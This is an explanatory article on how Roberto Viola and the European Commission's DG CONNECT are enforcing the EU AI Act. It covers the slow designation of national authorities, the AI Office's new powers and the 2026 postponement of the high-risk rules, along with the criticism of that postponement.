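# Roberto Viola on enforcing the EU AI Act: national authorities, the AI Office and the 2026–2027 deadlines

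## Viola's role and the timetable of the AI Act

Roberto Viola is an Italian engineer and civil servant who has headed the European Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), since 2015. DG CONNECT contains the AI Office, which supervises the makers of large AI models on the Commission's behalf. Both work under the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The last main stage is now due in August 2028.

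The Act regulates AI according to the harm it could do. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit or exams, or as safety components of regulated products. Their makers will have to meet detailed requirements. For chatbots and image generators, the requirements are lighter and concern disclosure. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because these models may pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm through, for instance, cyberattacks or chemical weapons.

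In July 2026 the EU changed part of the timetable through an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 as one piece of a wider Digital Omnibus package. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules, chiefly because the national authorities and the harmonised standards were late. (Harmonised standards are technical standards written at the Commission's request; a company that follows them gets a presumption that it complies with the matching legal duty.)

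### What a director-general decides

Viola came to AI from telecoms. According to the European Commission's official biography, *Roberto Viola* (2025), he was secretary general of AGCOM, Italy's media and telecoms regulator, from 2005 to 2012, chaired a European group of telecoms regulators in 2007, and joined DG CONNECT as deputy director-general in 2012. In telecoms, national regulators do most of the enforcement and Brussels coordinates them. The AI Act uses roughly the same arrangement for most AI systems.

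A director-general is the most senior official in a department and a career civil servant. He manages the staff (852 people in 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*), oversees the drafting of laws and guidance, and deals with national governments. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen since December 2024, sets the political direction. Neither can formally decide on new legislation alone. Shortly before the Commission presented its AI Act amendments in November 2025, Virkkunen said that they still needed approval from the College of Commissioners, in which all the commissioners decide together. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then had to agree on a text.

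The AI Office, which examines models and handles complaints, is one directorate of DG CONNECT. Its director in 2026 is Lucilla Sioli, and Viola is her superior. The Act gives the powers over model providers to the Commission as an institution, so neither of them holds those powers personally. When Viola speaks about enforcement, he speaks as the head of the department that drafts the rules and carries them out, and other people can overrule him.

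He appears still to hold the post. *Tlc*, an Italian wire report published by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor on 1 October 2026, quoted him as director-general at an event on fibre networks. No announcement of a successor has been found since, though he has held the post for eleven years and an interviewer asked him in 2024 about his next career step.

### Two levels of enforcement

National authorities enforce the Act for most AI systems. Every member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market and can investigate, order corrections and impose fines. It must also appoint at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk systems. One market surveillance authority in each country is also the single point of contact for the Commission and the public.

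Governments may give these jobs to existing bodies. In the guide *The AI Act*, Zenner (2024), a policy adviser in the European Parliament, cited Germany, which had chosen its national accreditation body as notifying authority and the Federal Network Agency for market surveillance. Zenner also counted 88 separate national responsibilities in the Act, 55 of them categories of enforcement work. Appointing an authority is therefore only a small part of what the Act requires of a government.

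The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has sole competence to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers, so national authorities cannot enforce them.

The division between the two levels is less clear for products that contain such a model. If a company sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. The AI Omnibus, adopted as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended the AI Office's supervision to cases where the model and the system are made by separate companies in the same corporate group, and to systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise a bank that licenses another company's model and builds a tool to score loan applicants. They also supervise most organisations that only use an AI system, even if the AI Office supervises the system's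 maker. There are exceptions for sectors with their own specialised supervisors. The European Data Protection Supervisor, a separate body, supervises AI systems in the EU's own institutions.

A national authority can ask the AI Office, through the single point of contact, to act on a system within the Office's jurisdiction. The AI Office then has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it will not.

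### The dates

| Rules | Original date | Date after the AI Omnibus | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | National authorities, AI Office and European Data Protection Supervisor, each for its own systems |
| Governance rules, including the appointment of national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Commission, towards member states |
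| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | AI Office, with powers only from 2 August 2026 |
| Commission's powers over model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | AI Office |
| Transparency duties (chatbots, deepfakes, AI-generated content) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, apart from the next row | As for the prohibitions |
| Machine-readable marking by generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | As for the prohibitions |
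| New prohibitions: non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | As for the prohibitions |
| General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged | AI Office |
| At least one national test environment | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | National authorities set it up |
| High-risk systems in listed areas (hiring, credit, education and others) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Mostly national authorities |
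| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Mostly national authorities |

The original dates are those Zenner drew from the 2024 text. The Commission's proposal of November 2025, which the Council of the EU circulated, gave the same two starting dates for the high-risk rules. The adopted regulation contains the new dates. The legislators signed it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first group of high-risk rules would have started to apply.

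The Act's rules often bind companies before anybody can enforce them. The first eight prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and the provisions on penalties followed in August 2025. Yet the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date enforcement of those prohibitions began, eighteen months after they took effect. Model providers had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content from August 2025, but the Commission had no power to compel them for the first year.

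Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This concession matters less as providers replace them with newer models, which must comply from the day of release.

The labelling grace period, which ended on 2 December 2026, covered only the duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and only for generative systems already on the market when that duty began. The duties to tell people that they are talking to a machine and to label deepfakes applied from 2 August. By then, more than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code of practice on meeting the transparency rules.

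The prohibitions that took effect on the same December day are the only part of the Omnibus that immediately made the Act stricter for companies. They cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if the system's purpose is to generate such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it. A user breaks the law only by using a system for that purpose. The European Commission's public guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices in total, while the independent explainer *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* lists ten, because the amendment inserted two separate points. The explainer also calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary, which is fair on the dates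 alone, since most of the timetable did not change. However, the Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules by sixteen months for the listed areas and twelve for regulated products, and those rules contain most of what national authorities will have to supervise.

Member states also have an extra year to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can develop and test a new AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision before selling it. Each state now needs at least one in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others.

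Some high-risk systems will remain exempt even after the new high-risk dates. If a company has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the EU market before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A CV-sorting program that first goes on sale in November 2027 could stay on the market unaltered for years. A later start date therefore increases the number of exempt systems. Public authorities, however, have until 2 August 2030 to bring their older high-risk systems into line, according to Zenner's summary of the 2024 text. The Omnibus moved machinery to its own sectoral law, and the Commission has to add equivalent AI requirements to that law that apply by 2 August 2028.

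### The record of Viola's views

The most authoritative source is an official letter of June 2025 about the national authorities, which Viola signed as director-general and which commits his department as a conference remark does not. Interviews give more of his own phrasing, but editors cut them, and a serving official has little freedom to depart from the Commission's line. *Q&A* (Puggioni, 2026), an interview for *The Parliament* magazine, presents him as the leader of the work to simplify the EU's AI, data and cybersecurity rules. Conference remarks are the weakest evidence unless a full recording exists, as it does for his 2024 talk on regulating AI at DLD, a technology conference in Munich. More often a reporter picks out a sentence or two, as Eunews (2025) did from an event on AI and the media in the European Parliament. Viola delivered his July 2026 statement in Geneva, published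 by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) as *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), on behalf of the EU and all its member states, so it is good evidence of the EU's position but hardly any of his own.

### The September 2024 interview

Viola set out his initial position in September 2024, about a month after the AI Act entered into force and five months before any of it applied. In an interview for Euronews, *AI needs no more rules, says EU Commission tech chief*, Armangau asked him what more needed doing in AI. Viola first listed top-tier computing infrastructure, "AI factories" where start-ups, researchers and established industry would work together, and wider use of AI by small firms. "I don't think additional AI regulation is needed," he then said. He said the AI Act was very comprehensive and now had to be applied. He grouped it with the EU's laws on online platforms,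 digital markets and data, and added, "For the time being, I think the priority should be enforcing those rules".

The headline is blunter than Viola's answer, which ruled out additional regulation only for the time being. He did not defend every provision of the existing Act or promise to keep to its dates. In the same answer he wanted regulation to be "straightforward yet effective", and elsewhere in the interview he spoke of streamlining and simplifying the EU's Cybersecurity Act. These remarks can be read as early signs of the later simplification drive. The delay is harder to reconcile with the interview. Viola named enforcement as the priority, but fourteen months later his department was working on a proposal to postpone the largest block of the rules, so he had at the least changed his mind about what was feasible. The legislators did not keep to "no additional regulation" either,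 since they added the prohibitions of December 2026.

Viola was cheerful about the practical side of enforcement. He told Armangau that he had expected trouble finding skilled people for the AI Office but had received hundreds of applications, and that the first recruits were just arriving. He liked to joke that people wanted to work on the "right side of the force". He was describing his own hiring, however, and did not say how many posts had been filled or how many applicants could test a frontier model. Armangau also asked whether enforcement rules should be harmonised worldwide to some degree. Viola said yes, but went on to describe looser cooperation, based on a shared understanding among allies and working relationships with the AI safety offices of the United States, Britain, Japan, Korea and Canada.

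Viola gave few details on enforcing the AI Act, and those concerned the Commission's own staff and its partners abroad. He did not mention the national authorities that would supervise most AI systems. Governments then had eleven months left to appoint them.

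## National authorities: Viola's letter and the missed deadline

On 25 June 2025, Viola signed a letter about the appointment of national authorities, which governments had to complete in a little over five weeks. His department emailed it to all 27 member states' missions in Brussels the next morning, with the subject line "Courtesy reminder about upcoming obligations under the AI Act". It was addressed to the deputy permanent representatives, diplomats who negotiate much of the EU's technical legislation for their governments. Estonia's public document register holds a copy of the letter, the European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The register also holds the covering note from Estonia's mission to the ministry in Tallinn, in which the mission wrote only that this was a request to designate authorities and that the deadline was 2 August.

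### What Viola asked for

Viola wrote that much of the supervision and enforcement would happen at national level, so governments had to set up their part of the system in time. He added that clear contact points and rules on fines were "an important step towards legal certainty for the market". A company selling an AI system in several countries wants to know which office can inspect the system and how much a violation could cost it. Viola also reminded the governments that regulators, academics and civil society around the world were watching how the EU would supervise its new rules.

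By 2 August 2025, each government had to send the Commission a list of its authorities, identify the single point of contact, report on the authorities' money and staff, and notify the Commission of its national rules on penalties.

The annex to the letter turned these into a long questionnaire. The Act sets default authorities for some sectors, such as the existing product-safety authorities for high-risk AI in regulated products. A government that chose others had to justify this and explain how the bodies would coordinate. It also had to name the legal basis for its market surveillance authorities' powers. Viola asked how governments would prevent conflicts of interest between notifying authorities and certifiers, whether different officials would assess and approve a certifier, and whether there were enough staff who understood computing, AI and fundamental-rights law.

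Viola evidently expected some governments to be late. He asked those without a law in place by 2 August to list the steps already taken and those remaining, with the timing of each, and to give an expected adoption date. He also asked them to disclose anything foreseeable in their "legislative, administrative or political context" that might change that date. He asked much the same about penalty laws. He offered no such alternative for the resources report, although a government without an authority would have had little to report.

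Viola's letter made no threats and did not mention infringement proceedings, the Commission's legal means of forcing a government to comply. He offered the help of two named officials and ended with an appeal to work together. No parliament was likely to start and finish a law in five weeks, so a form that revealed which governments would be late, and why, was probably the most useful thing he could still send, even if the lack of a threat could be taken as a sign that the deadline was soft.

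### What a missing authority changes

Besides ordering corrections and imposing fines, a market surveillance authority can monitor systems remotely and obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's public guide *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The authority can also propose joint investigations with the Commission, and it must accept complaints from any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act.

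Article 99 of the Act caps fines for prohibited practices at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap is €15 million or 3% for most other violations, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two figures, so one with a turnover of €40 million faces at most €2.8 million for a prohibited practice. The Omnibus extended this lower cap to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized, except for prohibited practices. Member states have to write the penalty rules within these limits, and may include warnings and other non-monetary measures.

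The Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly even where the government has not appointed an authority. A firm in such a country must still tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, but nobody there has the power to check that it does. Without a national penalty law, the country also cannot impose a fine, and a later law generally cannot punish conduct that ended before the law existed. Authorities in other countries can still act on a system sold in their own markets, and the Commission keeps its powers over model providers.

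A country without a notifying authority cannot approve organisations to certify high-risk systems. All 27 countries have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, but under the Omnibus these bodies request a company's AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority. Where there is none, they have to rely on whatever powers other laws give them. National authorities must also send their formal requests to the AI Office through the single point of contact.

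The postponement of the high-risk rules has made the need for national authorities less urgent, but their absence can still do harm. Suppose a small company uses someone else's image model to build an app that undresses people in photographs. The ban on such apps took effect on 2 December 2026. Unless the app is part of a very large platform, the AI Office has no jurisdiction over it, and a national authority has to act. Prosecutors may be able to use criminal law instead, but the AI Act's ban would go unenforced in a country that had appointed no authority.

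### Counting the authorities

Published counts disagree because some count the contact points on the Commission's website and others count the authorities that national law has designated. The law firm table in Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025) puts "designated" and "expected" authorities in a single column. The survey *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) includes authorities that governments had announced, proposed or designated, so its total would also be a poor measure of compliance unless the three were counted separately.

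In September 2025, the month after the deadline, the Commission's list had seven countries: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain (Newswav, *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance*). *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reported that the list had only eight of the 27 member states by March 2026. The new entry was Italy. In April, three of the eight entries (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) still had an asterisk, meaning that the national decision awaited final adoption.

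The latest available count of legal designations, from 17 June 2026, is by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and runs a widely used guide to the Act. It found that nine countries had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Twelve had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. The remaining six had designated no authority: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

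Of the nine countries with both authorities in law, three missed the deadline of 2 August 2025. Italy's law took effect in October 2025, Slovenia's in November and Finland's in January 2026. At most six of the 27 member states therefore had both authorities in law on time. Denmark was one of them, with a law that entered into force on the day of the deadline.

Put side by side, the two lists overlap in only five countries:

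| | Both authorities designated in law, June 2026 | Not both designated |
|---|---|---|
| On the Commission's list, April 2026 | Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Slovenia | Latvia, Luxembourg, Spain |
| Not on the list | Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Malta | The other 15 |

Luxembourg had a listed contact point, but the law to empower it had been in draft since December 2024. Denmark's digital agency had held its powers since the deadline but was still missing from the list eight months later. Slovenia was still marked with an asterisk, although its law had been in force since November. "Eight of 27" fairly described the Commission's web page but was a poor measure of how many countries could enforce the Act. The actual number was probably a little higher, though still a minority.

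Neither list covers the other two things Viola asked for. An authority that exists in law would be counted as complete on both lists, even if it had three employees and no penalty rules to apply.

### Why governments were late

The type of legal act affected how quickly countries designated their authorities. Ireland designated 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities through a statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation, with its enterprise minister as the contact point. Hungary used a government decree. Germany chose an act of parliament, and the federal cabinet adopted the draft on 10 February 2026, six months after the deadline. In June the Bundestag and the Bundesrat had yet to pass it. The draft makes the Federal Network Agency both market surveillance and notifying authority, so the planned division of roles that Zenner described in 2024 has since changed.

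Some governments also chose complicated designs. Poland is creating a new commission for AI, and the lower house of its parliament passed the bill on 11 June 2026. The Netherlands published a draft with ten sectoral authorities in April 2026. Spreading the work makes sense because a medicines agency knows more about medical devices than a telecoms regulator does, but each extra body needs powers, staff and a rule about which authority acts first. Estonia's delay is harder to explain. Its ministry received Viola's letter the day he sent it, but a year later the country had neither kind of authority.

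Governments also had a reason to wait for the Omnibus. They knew from November 2025 that the Commission wanted to change the high-risk dates and the division of work with the AI Office, so a parliament that legislated at once might have had to do so again within months. This is a reasonable excuse for delays in 2026, but it does not explain why governments missed the deadline, which had passed more than three months before the Commission proposed the changes. The legislators kept the deadline, and the only paragraph they changed in the Act's article on national authorities concerns the guidance these authorities may give to companies.

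Critics thought the delay did damage beyond the countries concerned. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped lead its negotiations on the Act, drew a comparison with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR also relies on national authorities, but it has stronger means of making them agree. Marcelin points out that data protection authorities must cooperate on cross-border cases under a "one-stop shop" and that their joint board can issue general guidance and opinions. The AI Act's equivalent, a board with one representative per member state, mainly advises and coordinates. The Act therefore has little to make national enforcement more even than it has been under the GDPR.

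Civil society groups made a more political charge, that governments had fed calls to pause the Act by failing to appoint authorities. The Omnibus partly supports this. In its recitals, the European Parliament and Council give the delay in appointing authorities as a reason for the postponement, so governments, as co-legislators, cited a problem they had helped create. Appointing the authorities on time would probably not have saved the original dates, because the standards would still have been missing.

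### Infringement proceedings

The Commission could have taken legal action. In its own guide, it warns that it may open an infringement procedure against a member state that fails to designate a market surveillance authority. The procedure begins with a letter of formal notice, which gives the government two months to reply. The Commission can then issue a reasoned opinion and, after that, refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

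There is no sign that the Commission has opened an infringement procedure over missing AI Act authorities. One may still exist, because the Commission's press summaries cover only the key decisions and the full list is in a separate register. The Commission has used the procedure for the same kind of failure under the EU's deforestation regulation. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for not properly designating or notifying authorities under that regulation. Their deadline had been 30 December 2023, so the Commission waited almost three years. At that pace, the first letters about AI authorities would go out around June 2028, shortly before the last of the high-risk rules apply.

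A single case is weak evidence, but it suggests that a lack of formal action sixteen months after the AI Act deadline is normal for the Commission and not necessarily a sign of special leniency towards AI. It also means that governments could ignore Viola's courtesy reminder with little short-term risk. They could expect years to pass before a court case, and Viola could not open one himself because the Commission as a whole makes that decision.

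### Moving some systems to the AI Office

Viola later raised another weakness of national enforcement, inconsistency, which would remain even if every government had appointed its authorities. In October 2025 he spoke about divergent national laws, and in a May 2026 interview he said that companies worry about authorities interpreting the rules differently. An EU regulation is supposed to give everyone the same text, but with 27 penalty regimes and several authorities in each country, it can easily be interpreted in different ways.

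The Omnibus deals with part of this problem by moving some systems from national authorities to the AI Office. *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, reports that since 2 August 2026 the new Article 75 has put the AI Office in sole charge of systems from the same company or group as their model, and of those in very large platforms and search engines. The chatbots and search assistants that most Europeans use now have one supervisor and one interpretation of the rules, whether or not a country such as Estonia has its own authority.

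National authorities will still supervise many systems, however. When a model's maker also builds the system, they supervise it if it is part of a regulated product or is intended for critical infrastructure or the courts. They also supervise certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions and, most importantly, most systems built on another company's model. Once the high-risk rules apply, a small firm selling recruitment software in ten countries will still deal with ten countries' authorities. It has as much reason as Google to fear conflicting interpretations, and it has fewer lawyers to deal with them. The transfer helps most with the largest companies, which is defensible given their reach, but it addresses only part of the worry Viola described.

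The AI Office gets strong powers over the systems it covers. It can order a company to explain its system and preserve its data, enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It can accept a company's commitments and make them binding. It can fine violations directly, up to the Article 99 ceilings, without waiting for a national penalty law. To enforce an order, it can impose periodic payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover per day. It can also recover its enforcement costs from a company that has broken the rules.

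Yet the AI Office will still need national help. If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority has to assist, with the police if necessary, and some inspections need approval from a national judge. National authorities can also carry out inspections on the AI Office's behalf. During the negotiations, the Council of the EU circulated a presentation that compared this to competition law, in which national authorities help the Commission with on-site investigations. The arrangement works less well in a country that has no designated authority.

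The AI Office also needs people. Under the final law, it "shall be allocated adequate resources", and a recital adds that it should have enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. Neither gives a number, and both leave the decision to the EU's normal budget procedure.

The Commission is still writing the detailed procedure. It published a ten-page draft implementing regulation on 12 October 2026. Rijo (2026) describes the draft in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, an article for the trade publication PPC Land. The Omnibus gives the AI Office five years to impose a fine, counted from the violation or, if it continues, from the day it stops. Under the draft, any of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a total of ten. A company under investigation could see the evidence against it only through outside advisers, presumably so that its own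 staff do not learn a rival's business secrets. These rules would cover AI systems under Article 75 but not the models themselves.

The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the regulation before the end of the year. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, broadly supported the draft, including the limitation periods, in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It asked for equal treatment of the parties on time limits and for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information. Such protection matters because investigators who have to examine a large company's AI from the outside will often depend on competitors, researchers or employees who are willing to talk.

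## Postponing the high-risk rules: Viola's case and the objections

Viola was worried about technical standards before he wrote to governments about their authorities. Speaking in London in March 2025, he warned that the EU's AI plans would "fall apart" without standards, according to *EU AI project will 'fall apart' without standards, Viola says* (Hersey, 2025), published on 17 March by the regulatory news service MLex. The standards were due in April 2025. The quoted words come from the headline, because only the article's opening is free to read and it paraphrases him. He may have meant more than the AI Act, since he also praised the work on "federating" European AI projects. He also said that parts of the Act could be simplified after consulting industry, eight months before the Commission proposed to do that.

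### What a standard gives a company

The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. Training data, for example, must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. A small firm that sells CV-sorting software has to work out which groups of applicants to check, how large a difference in error rates it can accept and what records would satisfy an inspector. Harmonised standards turn these requirements into concrete measures. Using them is voluntary, but most companies prefer to do so, especially small ones with few compliance staff, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from a technology trade association.

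The European Commission requests the standards, and two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft and publish them. The Commission then checks that each one accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. A standard gives companies the presumption of conformity only once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it. DIGITALEUROPE estimated that companies then typically need at least 12 months to build the standard into their products and procedures. By that estimate, the references for rules starting on 2 August 2026 should have appeared by August 2025.

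The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which it extended in June 2025 to August, according to Marcelin's timeline of the Act. The standards bodies missed both dates. By November 2025, the drafting committee's advisers expected only a few standards by mid-2026 and several others in late 2026 or 2027.

The first deadline looks unrealistic in hindsight. It allowed less than two years, but The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that a European standard takes six years on average and that the Commission now wants to cut this to four. The request also came more than a year before the EU published the final text of the Act, so the drafters began work on standards for a law that could still change.

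Commission officials blamed the delay largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication. But Adam Leon Smith, one of the independent experts leading the work, blamed it mainly on complexity, such as the need to reconcile fundamental rights protections with international standards. In Bertuzzi (2025), *We can't 'timebox' EU's AI standard setting, expert warns*, he called it an "oversimplification" to say that large technology companies were stalling on purpose.

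A company could still have complied without a standard, but it would have had to interpret each requirement itself, design its own tests, document why they were adequate and hope that the authorities in each country agreed. If the eventual standard used a different method, it might have had to redo part of the work. Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, had a harder problem because Article 43 of the Act lets them assess their own systems only if they apply harmonised standards or an official substitute. Otherwise they need an outside certifier, and few countries had an authority that could approve one.

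Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act for the Parliament during the negotiations, thought the debate blamed the standards too much. In Caroli (2025), *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, she pointed out that the Act can legally apply without standards but needs national enforcement bodies to work, and concluded that governments' delays were the bigger problem. She is right about the law. But if the authority had been ready and the standard had not, the firm with the CV software would have faced an inspector with full powers without having an agreed test to pass.

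The Act also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself when standards are late, and these give the same presumption of conformity. There is no sign that it did so for the high-risk rules. Writing them would probably have required the same scarce experts, but the option weakens the argument that postponement was the only choice without standards.

### From "no stop the clock" to a proposal

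The Commission publicly held to the original dates for most of 2025. When asked about a possible delay on 4 July, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "There is no stop the clock," and also ruled out a grace period and a pause (European Commission, *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025*, 2025). He explained that the legislators had written the deadlines into the Act, including August 2026 for high-risk systems, and that the Commission had to enforce them. He then mentioned the simplification omnibus due later in the year.

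The position was less firm than it sounded. Virkkunen had told Politico that week that the Commission would decide the following month whether to stop the clock, depending on the standards. When a reporter reminded Regnier of this, he did not contradict Virkkunen, and said the standards would be ready when they were ready.

On 22 September, Yvo Volman, the director for data in Viola's department, told the Parliament's civil liberties committee, "There is not going to be an overall moratorium on the AI Act" (Kroet, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*). When someone asked whether he was also ruling out a partial pause, he said only that the Commission wanted to support companies and make the rules work in practice, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Politico was already reporting that the Commission was considering a pause of six or twelve months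 for high-risk uses.

The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November. This was consistent with Volman's statement, because the proposal left much of the Act running, including the Commission's powers over model providers. In substance, though, it reversed Regnier's statement, which had named August 2026 as one of the deadlines that would not move. A company that believed him would have spent four and a half months preparing for a date that the Commission then tried to change. The proposal was consistent with his statement only in the technical sense that he was describing the law as it stood, and the Commission was asking the legislators to change it.

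Viola is not known to have commented publicly on a pause that summer, but his London warning suggests he already had reason to doubt the date.

### Viola's defence of the delay

Viola defended the postponement in a February 2026 interview with Euractiv. Only a second-hand summary is available, so his exact words are uncertain. According to the summary, he called the original deadlines unfair to European companies and said the delay gave the Commission time to issue guidance.

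Viola's fairness argument is open to question because the Act applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, so an American company faced the same deadline as a European one. His case is stronger if he meant that small firms, which include many European AI companies, depend more on standards because large companies can pay lawyers and engineers to work out their own approach. His point about guidance is partly an admission, since the Commission's own guidance was late and companies were waiting for his department as well as the standards bodies.

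Viola made a broader argument in an interview with *The Parliament* in May 2026. Puggioni asked whether the omnibus laws were creating more uncertainty than they removed, and Viola replied that their purpose was to "reduce uncertainty and cut red tape". He also said that AI companies had to move extremely fast, and that anything that brought a product to market sooner was a "make it or break it" opportunity. The published interview quotes him as saying that the AI Omnibus would cut costs and "[shorten] the application timeline". The magazine's square brackets show that an editor supplied or altered the word. Because the Omnibus lengthened the timeline, the phrase is not reliable evidence of his views.

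Viola put the possible savings for businesses at €5 billion by 2029, but this figure is of little use for judging the delay. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a paper from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, found that the Commission had added up the savings from a limited number of amendments across the digital package without subtracting any costs. Those costs include the money companies had already spent preparing for the August 2026 deadline before it moved.

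### Those who wanted a longer pause

Many companies thought the Commission was offering too little. In July 2025, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen for a "two-year clock-stop" on the Act to allow time for implementation and further simplification of the rules. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report shaped the EU's competitiveness policy, made a similar request in September. He said the first rules had caused no major complications, but the high-risk stage should wait "until we better understand the drawbacks" (Kroet and Genovese, *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*).

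Draghi's argument goes further than Viola's. Viola's concern is missing standards, so the rules can start once the standards exist. Draghi's concern is that nobody yet knows whether the rules themselves do more harm than good. Standards would not settle that question, and companies could spend heavily to comply with a bad rule. Draghi's position is weak because the pause could continue indefinitely. He named no test for when the EU should resume, and some of the drawbacks will become visible only when companies apply the rules. Viola told Puggioni that the EU's digital strategy was "anchored in" Draghi's report, but the Commission did not adopt Draghi's open-ended pause.

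DIGITALEUROPE wanted the legislators to pass the delay quickly as a separate law and then take their time over the substance. It argued that with only a few months to negotiate both, Parliament and Council would accept a poor reform to get the delay. EU laws took about 20 months to negotiate in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, and the AI Act took 39 from proposal to publication. The changes the association wanted included moving the AI requirements for all regulated products into the laws for each sector. The final Omnibus did this only for machinery.

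### Those who saw lost protection

More than 50 organisations, including the rights group Access Now and the European consumer organisation BEUC, warned in July 2025 that reopening or delaying the Act would weaken accountability, and said there was no credible evidence that deregulation was needed. When the proposal came out, BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, called it "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that people might be harmed without knowing it, for example if they were refused a loan because of a biased model or charged more for insurance because of their predicted health. Both spoke to Armangau for *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*.

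Norwood's concern applies directly to the high-risk rules, which cover credit scoring and some insurance. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still protect a rejected borrower during the delay, but they mostly help after the decision. The postponed rules would have made the system's maker test its data and keep records beforehand. The Jacques Delors Centre added that the Commission had never assessed the risks the delay would create for people. The Commission had argued that the changes were technical and needed no impact assessment, which is hard to accept for a sixteen-month postponement of rules meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

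The charge about Big Tech is less convincing when applied to the delay. Large American companies sell high-risk systems, but so do banks, machine makers and small software firms, and European chief executives were among the most vocal in asking for a pause. Eyes on Europe's *Digital Omnibus* does argue that the large American companies can use the extra time to collect data and strengthen their position before the stricter rules begin. Reyna was judging the whole digital package, and his criticism applies better to its proposals on personal data.

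Viola answered this charge by saying that smaller companies carry a disproportionate share of the regulatory burden and would benefit from the changes. He said less about lost protection. When Puggioni asked him how to understand the Commission's "shift toward deregulation", he talked about the partnership with the United States, investment and industrial policy. He did not dispute the word "deregulation" or mention people affected by AI systems.

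### Six days to spare

Caroli's main objection was that the Commission had put the delay into a larger and more contentious law when it could have proposed a "quick fix", a short amendment to the article containing the dates, which might have passed in a couple of months. If Parliament and Council had not finished by 2 August 2026, the original rules would have started to apply, perhaps for only a few months, until the postponement took effect. Caroli pointed to the omnibus on sustainability rules, where Parliament had needed nearly nine months just to agree its negotiating position. Parliament and Council had a little over eight months to finish the entire AI proposal.

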